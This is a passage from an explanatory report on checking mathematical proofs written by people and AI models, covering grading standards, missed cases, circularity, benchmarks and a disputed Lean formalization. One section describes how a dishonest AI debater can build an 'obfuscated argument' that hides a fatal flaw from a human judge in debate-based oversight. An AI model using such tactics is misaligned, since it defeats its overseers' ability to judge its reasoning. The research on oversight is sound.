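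Other standards vary in strictness. Pandit and colleagues' strict rule gives no credit for an inference from an unsupported premise. Naik and colleagues' "Skeptical Grading" prompt, which they wrote later as part of a more balanced set, is near the lenient end. It accepts small gaps that are trivial to fill and rejects a proof only for a "specific, unfixable flaw", whereas under "Proof Repair" a needed repair is grounds for rejection.

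*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts a gap as critical if the rest of the proof depends on the missing step and a competent reader cannot fill it in by standard methods. This policy ignores omitted algebra that a reader can fill in mechanically, while Petrov and colleagues count a long omitted calculation as a flaw even if its method is clear. *QED-Nano* (2026) gives conservative partial credit for a plausible step with too little justification.

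Any standard that depends on a "competent reader" must also specify the field in which the reader is competent. Sun's step-by-step checker rejected a valid research-level proof because it did not assume that a certain subgroup of a Lie group was linear, meaning roughly that one can represent its elements as matrices. Specialists in that area take this for granted, although it doesn't hold under the general definition. They would see no need for the proof to state it, but the checker treated it as a missing essential condition.

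Formalization reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into a formal system and attributes 17 gaps in Book III to Euclid's own reasoning. The count excludes routine details that only the formal system required, and the paper acknowledges that what counts as a gap is subjective.

### How the standard changes the number of missed errors

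In a made-up set of 100 proofs, 60 justify every step, 25 skip only an easy step, 10 assert something true that would take real work to prove, and 5 depend on a false claim. A checker accepts all 85 proofs in the first two groups, 6 of the 10 with a substantial gap, and 2 of the 5 with a false claim. The checker's verdicts are the same in every row of this table, and only the definition of a flaw changes.

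| What counts as a flaw | Flawed proofs | Flawed proofs accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim without a written reason | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| A substantial gap or a false claim | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Only a false claim | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The same checker misses 33 errors under the strictest definition and 2 under the most lenient. It also rejected 4 proofs that asserted something true but hard to prove. Those rejections count as correct in the first two rows and as false in the third.

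Real studies also differ in this way. Petrov and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to count a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and gave skipping an easy step as an example of a one-point penalty. A proof that loses one point for such an omission is correct by this standard, but flawed in Naik and colleagues' main results, which require full marks on proofs scored out of 7. Accepting that proof therefore counts as a correct judgment in one study and a missed error in the other. When Naik and colleagues also counted 6-point proofs as correct, the balanced accuracy of most of their models changed.

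The right standard depends on the purpose of the check. If a mathematician only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a correct repair by the checker is enough, as long as it is written down for others to examine. If the aim is to grade the model that wrote the proof, the model shouldn't get credit for the checker's repair. In the x³ + x example, the mathematician can repair the step by differentiating the function, but a grader should mark the step wrong because the reason given for it is invalid.

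## Why is a missing case hard to notice?

A missing case is harder to notice than an unproved claim because there is nothing on the page for a checker to challenge. If a proof splits a problem into cases and leaves one out, every sentence in it may be true, and it may handle the other cases correctly. To notice the omission, a checker has to work out independently which cases the statement requires and compare them with the cases in the proof.

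### A harmless omission and a fatal one

Suppose a proof sets out to show that the square of an integer always leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3:

- If n = 3k, then n² = 9k², which leaves remainder 0.
- If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 9k² + 6k + 1, which leaves remainder 1.
- So the square of every integer leaves remainder 0 or 1.

The proof omits the case n = 3k + 2, where n² = 9k² + 12k + 4 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, so the remainder is again 1 and the conclusion is true. The proof's only error is the word "so", because the two cases don't cover integers such as 2, 5 and 8. A checker who tests the conclusion on examples will never find a counterexample.

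A missing case can also hide a false conclusion. Suppose a proof claims that if n is not divisible by 5, then n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. It checks n = 5k + 1, where n² = 25k² + 10k + 1, and n = 5k + 4, where n² = 25k² + 40k + 16 = 5(5k² + 8k + 3) + 1. Both calculations are correct, but the proof omits n = 5k + 2, where n² = 25k² + 20k + 4, and n = 5k + 3, where n² = 25k² + 30k + 9 = 5(5k² + 6k + 1) + 4. The remainder is 4 in both omitted cases, so the claim is false for n = 2, for example.

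A reader could easily overlook that this proof leaves out half of the numbers it is about. Every integer not divisible by 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of 3, so two cases are enough for 3. For 5, the same two cases leave out the numbers that are two away from a multiple of 5. Nothing on the page shows this difference, so the checker has to work out which cases are possible to see that some are missing.

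Pandit and colleagues' guidelines have annotators mark the last step as incorrect when the main proof misses a case, because there is "no concrete step to mark". If the omission is in the proof of an intermediate result, annotators mark the step that states the result. A step-by-step checker therefore has to catch the error at a line that may look like a formality.

The guidelines illustrate this with a proof about all real numbers that has one case for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, but proves the positive case only for integers. The example is meant to show that positive non-integers are missing, but the two cases also leave out zero, which the guidelines don't mention.

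### How well models notice omissions

*AdvancedMathBench* provides the closest measurement for proofs by sorting the errors that model checkers missed. Its "incomplete argument" category covers proofs that omit a necessary case, a boundary condition or a key derivation, or that stop too early. GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, accepted 112 flawed proofs, of which 14 (12.5%) had an error of this kind. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller model, accepted 251, of which 45 (17.9%) had one. Unjustified leaps were more common, with 51 missed by GPT-5.5 and 100 by Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

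These are shares of the missed errors, so they don't give the chance that a checker misses an incomplete argument. They don't isolate missing cases either. In one of the paper's examples, a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so lost the case where x tends to −∞, which the paper classifies as misreading the problem.

In a direct comparison outside mathematics, models were much worse at detecting missing answers than wrong extra ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models answer keys for 240 questions about word meanings and asked them to correct the keys. The models detected 71–86% of the wrong answers when a key contained two extra ones, but only 10–15% of the missing answers when it lacked two valid ones. The largest model did somewhat better on missing answers, but only by proposing many unsupported additions.

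*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked which lines were missing. On sets of code changes, none of the 14 models scored above 40%. Three of them also looked for inserted lines in similar documents, and all three scored at least 86%. The models did far better at finding missing lines when a placeholder marked each gap. The researchers suggest that the models' attention mechanism has trouble with gaps because a gap contains nothing to attend to. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

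In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used medical notes to test a remedy that is also relevant to proofs. They gave model judges consultation transcripts together with notes that contained a known error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below a correct version of it. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

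The judges improved when they listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. But the two versions of this method still caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of correct notes by mistake. Both versions had trouble when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. A proof that lists three cases but proves only two might mislead a checker in the same way.

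A checker has no transcript or original document to compare a proof with, and must derive the list of cases from the statement being proved. This is sometimes easier than listing the facts in a conversation; there are only five possible remainders on division by 5, for example. Trouble noticing omissions may also be particular to models, since physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other planted errors.

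Even a checker that finds a missing case may not reject the proof. According to *QEDBench*, model judges often identify a fatal flaw and still give generous partial credit. In one of its examples, GPT-5.2 Pro identified that a construction fails whenever q < p. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a graph theory solution and missed that it lacked a necessary assumption that the graph is connected. This omission is also a missing case, since the argument doesn't cover disconnected graphs.

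### Generalizing from instances

In the most extreme version of this flaw, a proof checks some individual values and omits all the others. The classic warning is the expression n² + n + 41. It is prime for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 39, which is forty successes in a row. At n = 40, it is

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 · 41 + 41 = 41² = 1681

which is not prime. A checker who tries a dozen small values will only confirm the false claim. It is more useful to write the expression as n(n + 1) + 41 and ask when it must have a factor. If n or n + 1 is a multiple of 41, the whole expression is divisible by 41, and n = 40 is the first positive value where this happens.

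Sometimes a finite number of instances is enough. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 different inputs are the same polynomial, so a proof may check d + 1 inputs and cite this fact. No such fact extends the primality of n² + n + 41 from the first few values of n to all of them. A checker needs to ask what connects the instances in the proof to the rest.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to problem A6 of the 2023 olympiad shortlist went from an equality at a single input to a general claim, with nothing to show that the other inputs were missing. Human annotators working for Pandit and colleagues objected that the equality "holds only at one point" and is not a polynomial identity, so the coefficients need not match. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are both 1 at x = 1, but they have different coefficients and differ everywhere else.

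### A missing branch in an olympiad proof

The 2024 shortlist problem on which Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case, problem A1, asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. To prove it, one has to show that every other α fails for some n.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that every such α has the form m + β, where m is odd and 2/3 ≤ β < 1. This omits the case where m is even and β is between 0 and 1/3. The annotators also found that the proof did not adequately justify its use of Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of α, 2α, 3α and so on are spread.

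The missing branch includes 2.1, with m = 2 and β = 0.1. For n = 10, the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 21 = 111, which is not a multiple of 10. So 2.1 fails, as the theorem requires, and a checker who tested the final answer with this value would find nothing wrong. As in the proof about squares and 3, the conclusion is true but the argument doesn't establish it.

Unlike that proof, this one contains a false sentence. The number 2.1 is not an even integer, and it doesn't have the form that Claude Sonnet 4 claimed. But the sentence looks like it introduces notation, and checkers tend to accept notation without asking for a proof. When a proof begins "write n as", the form it gives may exclude some values of n.

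### Cases that the statement does not require

A checker that looks hard for missing cases may also flag a proof that covers them all. The proof about squares and 3 could be completed with a single line, (3k ± 1)² = 3(3k² ± 2k) + 1, which covers both 3k + 1 and 3k + 2, since 3k + 2 is one less than 3(k + 1). The completed proof would have only two written cases, so a checker that expected three would wrongly reject it.

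Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report similar mistakes in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, producing 1,395 proofs. Another model judged these proofs and was also given the corresponding proofs from Thomas Heath's English translation. It was told to reject a proof with a missing case, but to accept a general argument that covered several cases at once.

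The judge and a separate automated check for geometric contradictions flagged 29 proofs as wrong. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed all 29, confirmed that 26 were wrong and overturned the other 3. All three had been flagged for supposedly missing cases, in Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The statements given to the model were only about square numbers, but Heath's proofs also deal with cubes. The judge compared the proofs with Heath's and treated the absence of cubes as an error.

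The judge mistakenly took its list of cases from another proof. Doing this can also make a judge overlook a missing case, because the reference proof may omit it too. The cases should come from the statement, but then the statement has to be complete. In Heath's printed translation, both propositions have a second sentence about cubes, so the dataset seems to have shortened them. The judge would have been right if the model had been asked to prove the full propositions, but the experts were right about the statements it was given.

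The review provides little evidence about the missing cases that the judge overlooked, because the experts examined only 18 proofs besides the flagged ones, and all 18 took a different route from Heath's. The automated checks flagged no errors in one run each by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

Excessive strictness is common in other settings too. *AdvancedMathBench* attributes 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness, which includes rejecting a proof for omitting conventional steps or for using a different but equivalent convention at a boundary.

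Graders may disagree about whether a missing case matters. Petrov and colleagues tolerate a missing edge case if it is easy to settle, while Pandit and colleagues mark any uncovered case as an error. The case n = 3k + 2 takes one line to settle, but it contains a third of all integers, so it would be odd to call it an edge case.

### How to check coverage

An orderly list of cases, such as 5k + 1 and 5k + 4, can easily seem complete, so the checker should write down exactly what the statement covers before reading the proof's cases. In problem A1, the proof that other values fail must cover every real number that is not an even integer. The claim about 5 covers every integer that is not a multiple of 5.

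Next, the checker should divide the domain using properties that every member either has or lacks. For problem A1, m is the integer part of α and β is the remainder. The integer m is either odd or even, and β is either zero or positive. That gives four combinations, and the combination of even m with β = 0 is just the even integers, which the domain excludes. Three remain:

| m | β | Example | In Claude Sonnet 4's stated case? |
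|---|---|---|---|
| odd | zero | α = 1 | No |
| odd | positive | α = 1.8 | Only if β is at least 2/3 |
| even | positive | α = 2.1 | No |

The cases in a proof must together cover every member of the domain. They can overlap without harm, unless the proof is counting something and might count an item twice. For each part of the domain, the checker should find either a separate argument or a general one that applies to it.

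A phrase such as "the other cases are similar" needs its own check. Pandit and colleagues required their annotators to confirm that the earlier argument carries over. In the claim about 5, someone might prove the case 5k + 1 and call the rest similar. The algebra for 5k + 2 is similar, but the remainder is 4 instead of 1. The phrase "without loss of generality" needs the same care. A proof about two numbers may assume that a ≤ b only if swapping a and b leaves the problem unchanged.

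Finally, the checker should test boundary cases, such as zero, one, the empty set, the endpoints of an interval and the point where two quantities are equal. The proof's own operations can create more. For example, dividing both sides of x² = x by x gives x = 1 and loses the solution x = 0. A theorem with a condition also creates a boundary, because the proof needs another argument where the condition fails. The usual form of Weyl's theorem requires α to be irrational, so a proof that uses it must deal with rational α separately.

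On harder problems, listing the cases may be most of the work. Claude Opus 4.1 omitted some of the possible shapes in the research-level question about decorated graphs, and a checker who listed the shapes by the same method could easily omit the same ones. Counting them in a different way would be safer, for example with a short program that generates every graph with three edges and discards those that break the rules.

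## How can every step look right when the argument is circular or the error is spread out?

A circular proof can consist entirely of true sentences and, unlike a proof that omits a case, have nothing missing from the page. A checker has to compare several lines to find the circularity, or to find an error spread over several steps.

### Arguments as graphs

A checker can draw an argument's dependencies as a graph. Each claim is a point, and an arrow runs from each claim to every claim that relies on it. Axioms and hypotheses have no incoming arrows. The argument is circular if the arrows lead from some claim back to itself.

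Every step in a circular argument can be valid. If 5 is even, then 6 is odd, and if 6 is odd, then 5 is even. Both inferences are valid, but both claims are false. A circle of valid steps shows only that its claims are either all true or all false.

To test a proof for loops, a checker can first mark the axioms and hypotheses as established, then mark every claim whose premises are all marked, repeating this second step until no more claims qualify. Any claim left unmarked is in a loop or relies on one.

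Two legitimate kinds of proof can look circular. In a proof by induction, the claim for n relies on the claim for n − 1. A diagram of the proof with a single point for "the claim" has an arrow from that point to itself. With a separate point for each value of n, the arrows all run one way, starting from the base case. The other kind shows that several statements are equivalent, for example by proving that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. These implications do form a loop, but they are enough to prove the theorem, which is only that the three statements are all true or all false.

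Lean rules out circular proofs because a theorem can cite only results that Lean has already accepted. A prose proof has no such safeguard, and it can be circular even if each line cites only earlier lines and known theorems, because the proof of one of those theorems may rely on the result being proved.

### Circularity in a calculus proof

Calculus students often use L'Hôpital's rule to find the limit of sin x / x as x tends to 0. Under suitable conditions, the rule says that if two functions both tend to 0, their quotient has the same limit as the quotient of their derivatives. The proof takes three lines:

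1. As x tends to 0, both sin x and x tend to 0.
2. The derivative of sin x is cos x, and the derivative of x is 1.
3. By L'Hôpital's rule, sin x / x has the same limit as cos x / 1, which is 1.

All three lines are true. But a typical textbook proof that the derivative of sine is cosine starts from the identity

(sin(x + h) − sin x) / h = cos x · (sin h / h) + sin x · (cos h − 1) / h

and lets h tend to 0. To get cos x, it needs to know that sin h / h tends to 1, which is the limit that the three-line proof sets out to find. The dependencies are:

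| Claim | Relies on |
|---|---|
| sin x / x tends to 1 | the derivative of sine; L'Hôpital's rule |
| The derivative of sine is cosine | the limit of sin x / x; the addition formula for sine |

Whether the proof is circular depends on how the course defines sine. Some courses define it as the infinite series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …. Differentiating this series term by term gives the series for cosine without using the limit, so the proof is not circular in those courses. A checker can't tell from the three lines which definition the proof relies on.

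The usual geometric proof compares areas to show that sin x < x < tan x for x between 0 and π/2, so sin x / x lies between cos x and 1 and must tend to 1 as x tends to 0. The proof uses the formula for the area of a sector of a circle, but one common derivation of the area of a circle cuts it into thin triangles and uses the same limit. The geometric proof therefore needs a derivation of the area formula that avoids the limit.

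The same limit can illustrate three forms of circularity:

- **Open circularity.** "For small x, sin x / x gets arbitrarily close to 1, so its limit is 1." The premise is the conclusion in nearly the same words, and an attentive reader can see this on the page.
- **A disguised restatement.** "The graph of sine has slope 1 at the origin, so sin x / x tends to 1." This sounds like a geometric reason, but the slope at the origin is by definition the limit of (sin h − sin 0) / h, which is the limit of sin h / h. The checker has to unpack the word "slope" to notice.
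- **A loop through a cited lemma.** In the proof by L'Hôpital's rule, the lemma about the derivative of sine is true and the proof applies it correctly. The checker has to find out how the lemma was proved.

Guo, Liu and colleagues define circular reasoning as using the desired conclusion, or an equivalent version of it, as an explicit or hidden premise. A grader who sees only the submitted proof can apply this definition to the first two forms, but the third depends on a proof that may be in another book. Looking up the lemma to confirm that it is true doesn't help, and may wrongly reassure the checker. This may be part of why graders report so few circular arguments in model-written proofs.

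### Planted errors in PRMBench

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 process reward models and 11 language models acting as critics detect different kinds of error, including one they call circular logic. They took correct step-by-step solutions from PRM800K, an existing dataset with step labels, and used GPT-4o to rewrite them with planted errors. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps.

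The score combines a model's performance on correct steps with its performance on flawed ones. Random guessing scores 50. These are the averages for each group of models, along with the scores of human volunteers:

| Planted error | Process reward models | Open-weight critics | Proprietary critics | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 51.0 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
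| False statement | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule that does not apply here | 56.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| False statement made with confidence | 64.2 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| None (a different correct solution) | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
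| Overall | 57.7 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 |

On circular logic, the process reward models and the open-weight critics did little better than guessing. The best score was 63.8, by an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0. But Song and colleagues use this category for a form of redundancy, in which a solution goes from A to C, back to A, and then on to B. Deleting the detour leaves a valid route from A to B, so these solutions are not circular arguments in this report's sense. In the proof by L'Hôpital's rule, deleting the loop leaves no reason to believe the conclusion. A model that accepts the detour has overlooked unnecessary steps, but it has not accepted an invalid argument.

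Contradictions between steps are closer to spread-out errors, because the checker has to compare two lines. On contradictions, the process reward models averaged 58.1 and the proprietary critics 68.6. A contradiction is easy to recognize once someone puts the two lines side by side, whereas the lines of a spread-out error may still look compatible.

The models also tended to accept flawed steps more often than they rejected correct ones. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, judged 95.5% of the correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of the flawed ones. The Gemini model with the best score on circular logic judged 89.0% of the correct steps and 49.8% of the flawed ones correctly.

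Error labels can be wrong even when researchers planted the errors themselves. One published example asks for the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos θ. The original solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. GPT-4o added a detour that uses the formula for the sum of two sines. The benchmark labels the line stating this formula as an error, although the formula is true and merely unhelpful. Gemini gave that line full marks, which counted against the model.

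The altered solution ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". Planted errors can leave clues like this, which are unusual when a model makes a real mistake. Planted errors also appear in solutions that were correct before the alteration, whereas a model's own mistake may have shaped everything after it.

Volunteers inspected 10% of the data and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, up to about 500 of the 6,216 problems could have a faulty alteration. The human scores come from three people with a bachelor's degree or equivalent. They divided the nine categories among themselves, with 50 problems in each, so the human score of 81.7 for circular logic is one person's result on 50 problems. The models tested are old, and newer ones may score much higher.

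### A symbol that changes meaning

The best-known spread-out errors in analysis concern limits of functions. A sequence of functions f_1, f_2, f_3, … converges pointwise to f if, at every point x, the values f_n(x) tend to f(x) as n grows. There is a tempting false proof that if every f_n is continuous, then f is continuous too. It starts by fixing a point x and a number ε > 0.

1. Since f_n(x) tends to f(x), choose N so that |f_N(x) − f(x)| < ε/3.
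2. Since f_N is continuous, choose δ > 0 so that |f_N(y) − f_N(x)| < ε/3 for every y within δ of x.
3. By the choice of N, |f(y) − f_N(y)| < ε/3.
4. Adding these inequalities gives |f(y) − f(x)| < ε for every y within δ of x, so f is continuous at x.

The sequence f_n(x) = xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. Every function in the sequence is continuous, but the limit is not, because xⁿ tends to 0 for x below 1 and always equals 1 at x = 1.

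Take x = 1 and ε = 0.3, so each of the first three steps must hold to within 0.1. At x = 1, step 1 holds for any N, so choose N = 10. Step 2 then holds at y = 0.99, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, which is within 0.1 of 1. But step 3 fails, because f(0.99) is 0 and 0.904 is not within 0.1 of 0.

A reader may try to fix step 3 by choosing N based on y. At y = 0.99, N = 230 is enough, because 0.99²³⁰ is about 0.099. But step 2 then fails, because 0.099 is not close to 1. With N = 230, step 2 needs y to be above about 0.9995. Raising y to 0.9996 satisfies step 2, but step 3 then needs N to be at least 5,756, and with that N step 2 fails again.

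Steps 1 and 2 are true if N depends only on x, and step 3 is true if N can also depend on y. Each step has a true reading, but no single reading makes all four true. A checker who judges each step generously and on its own can therefore accept them all.

The second reading produces a loop, this time among choices rather than claims. We choose δ after N, because δ depends on how steep f_N is, and then consider points y within δ of x. If N also depends on y, then N determines δ, δ restricts y, and y determines N. In a sound proof, the choices have an order in which each depends only on earlier ones.

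Writing the dependencies into the symbols makes the error much easier to spot. If N is written as N(x) in step 1, then step 3 is about f_{N(x)} at the point y, but step 1 only covers the point x. The theorem is true under the stronger assumption of uniform convergence, which gives one N that works at every point. Cauchy published a version of the false theorem in 1821, and Abel pointed out an exception a few years later, though historians still disagree about what Cauchy meant by convergence.

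This differs from a local slip that later steps reuse. Suppose a solution contains the line 7 × 8 = 54 and uses 54 in the next ten lines. The first line is wrong on any reading, and a checker can correct it and recalculate the rest. In the proof about limits, one grader might mark step 3 as wrong because N depends on x, and another might mark step 1 because the N chosen there should work everywhere, but neither label shows that the two lines conflict.

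Long research proofs often have many such choices. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes expert reviews of proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. It reports no substantive error in one of them, the construction of a "non-sofic" group, but notes that one reviewer particularly emphasized the hierarchy of auxiliary parameters, which is the same concern about the order of choices.

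### Flaws that nobody can locate

A checker may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to say which step fails. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it while testing debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems defend different answers and a human judge decides between them. In their experiments, human debaters argued about physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

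They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no smaller prime factors picks some number X and makes two claims:

- The number has no prime factor below X.
- The number has no smaller prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but they would need to know roughly where the factors are to say which. Anyone who could always identify a false claim could factor the number by trying different values of X and halving the range each time. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about a thousand answers would be enough.

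Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims are all true only about once in 1,024 tries. The debater can be almost certain that at least one is false without knowing which.

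Spot checks are little help. If a dishonest argument has one flawed step among its 1,000 and a judge examines 100 at random, the judge has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. The other 90% of the time, every step the judge examines is correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

Unlike the proof about limits, an obfuscated argument contains a false step, but that step is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge with the resources to check every step could have both debaters write out their arguments in full and run a checker over them. The problem therefore matters less for an olympiad proof of thirty steps than for an argument too long to check completely. It also arises when the checker raises false alarms, because the user then has to tell them apart from the real flaw.

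*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short computation, while a version that a human could judge is too long for the system to write out. Debate protocols therefore break the problem into smaller ones and follow only some of the branches, which lets a dishonest debater hide an error.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address a weakness in earlier debate protocols. According to an abstract from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest debater in those protocols can use an efficient strategy that leaves the honest opponent with a much harder problem to solve. In the new protocol, one system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is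 too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge.

The estimator can lower its probabilities slightly across many claims without locating the flaw. The prover gains only by identifying a wrong probability, and a dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't do that reliably.

The guarantee that an honest prover can win relies on an assumption called stability. Roughly, this means that very small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion. If a correct argument is unstable, the protocol may fail to accept it, although a prover still gains nothing by being dishonest. The result is a theorem about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show how well the protocol works with real models.

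Stability is a demanding assumption for mathematics, because one false step can ruin a proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 necessary steps whose errors are independent. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being sound, the whole proof has a 37% chance. At 99.99% per step, it has a 90% chance, so a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate can change whether the proof seems likely to be sound. Prover-estimator debate is therefore more useful for arguments with several independent lines of support than for a single long chain of deductions.

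### Sound steps, wrong theorem

Barnes and Christiano also found arguments in which every claim was correct but the overall implication was misleading. They added a rule that lets a debater ask whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. Readers of a mathematical proof need to ask the same question, even when a machine has checked every step.

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who formalizes the claim "a − b is never negative" for natural numbers can easily prove it, even though in ordinary arithmetic it is false whenever b is larger than a. Lean checks the proof correctly, but the minus sign in the formal statement doesn't have its usual meaning.

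A dispute over a much longer formal proof began after OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026 that one of its models had disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture is about groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition or the composition of symmetries. Every group G has a group von Neumann algebra L(G), an algebra of operators built from G. Different groups sometimes give the same algebra. For instance, two-digit binary numbers form one group when added with a carry (dropping any third digit) and a different group when added without one. With a carry, 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. Without a carry, 01 + 01 = 00, so two copies are enough. Both groups' algebras consist of four copies of the complex numbers.

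Connes's conjecture says that this can't happen for a certain class of infinite groups. Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the groups must be ICC, meaning that they are infinite and every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite. (The conjugacy class of g consists of all the elements hgh⁻¹.) They must also have Kazhdan's property (T), which restricts how a group can act on certain spaces. Proving a counterexample therefore means showing four things about a pair of groups: they are ICC, they have property (T), they are different, and their algebras are the same.

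*ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's construction, a far more elaborate version of adding with and without a carry. In the basic pair of groups, only one has elements that first return to the identity after four steps. According to the audit of OpenAI's proofs, the formal theorem covers an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra.

J. L. Nielsen argues in a PhilArchive preprint that OpenAI's disproof is invalid and that the conjecture remains open. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer quotes in a post of September 13, 2026, Nielsen claims to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and found "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also claims to have formalized both obstructions in Lean with no errors and no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

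Compiling the code can't settle this disagreement. If both sets of code compile, use the same definitions and add no extra assumptions, they can't prove contradictory statements unless Lean's own logic is inconsistent. It is much more likely that at least one of them proves something other than what its author says. The remaining questions are whether OpenAI's definitions match the conjecture and whether Nielsen's obstructions apply to the same groups.

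A poor definition can make a hard theorem trivial. Suppose the code counted two algebras as the same whenever they were the same as vector spaces, ignoring multiplication. Any two infinite groups of the relevant kind would then pass, and the theorem would say nothing about the conjecture. (This is an illustration, not one of Nielsen's objections.)

A reader checking the match can focus on the final statement and the definitions it uses, since Lean has checked the steps in between. They can also test the definitions on familiar groups. The free group on two generators should be ICC, but the integers should not, because each of their conjugacy classes has only one element. The group of 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1 should have property (T), and the integers should not. These tests can show that a definition is wrong, but they can't prove that it is right.

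Other evidence against the conjecture doesn't depend on OpenAI's code. Zhou gives a separate counterexample, found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools under his guidance. It keeps the same two component groups throughout and changes only how one acts on the other. Zhou checked the whole argument himself and used Lean for selected parts. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another counterexample, a pair of groups built from 4 × 4 integer matrices. Weisstein's reference entry treats the conjecture as disproved, and the audit concludes that the case against it no longer rests on OpenAI's argument alone.

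These counterexamples are not fully independent. Zhou notes that his construction and OpenAI's rely on the same general principle, and AI systems did much of the work on both. The formal support for Zhou's result is also incomplete, because *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formalized mathematics, lists its formalization as conditional.

Still, the separate constructions make it likely that the conjecture is false. They don't answer Nielsen's objections to OpenAI's code, and those objections could be correct even if the conjecture is no longer open. Settling them would require comparing the definitions in both sets of code with the standard ones.

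## How can invalid reasoning reach a correct answer and pass as sound?

A solution to a question with a short final answer can give the correct answer even though its steps don't establish it, whereas a formal proof can have sound steps but prove the wrong theorem.

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is the classic example of an invalid step that gives the correct answer, 1/4. The same step can be tried on any fraction of two-digit numbers whose numerator ends in the digit that its denominator starts with. There are 360 such fractions below 1 without a zero digit, and cancelling gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Checking only that the answer for 16/64 is 1/4 would not show that the method fails for the other 356.

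A solution can also fail without containing a false statement. Suppose a student has to find the largest area of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and writes "assume it is a square, so each side is 5 and the area is 25." The answer is correct, but the student hasn't shown that other rectangles have smaller areas. One line would show this, since the sides of any such rectangle are 5 + t and 5 − t, which gives an area of 25 − t². The same assumption sounds just as natural in a similar problem where it is wrong. If a wall forms one side and 20 units of fencing form the other three, a square has an area of about 44.4, but a 5 by 10 rectangle has an area of 50.

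### How a wrong method ends at the right answer

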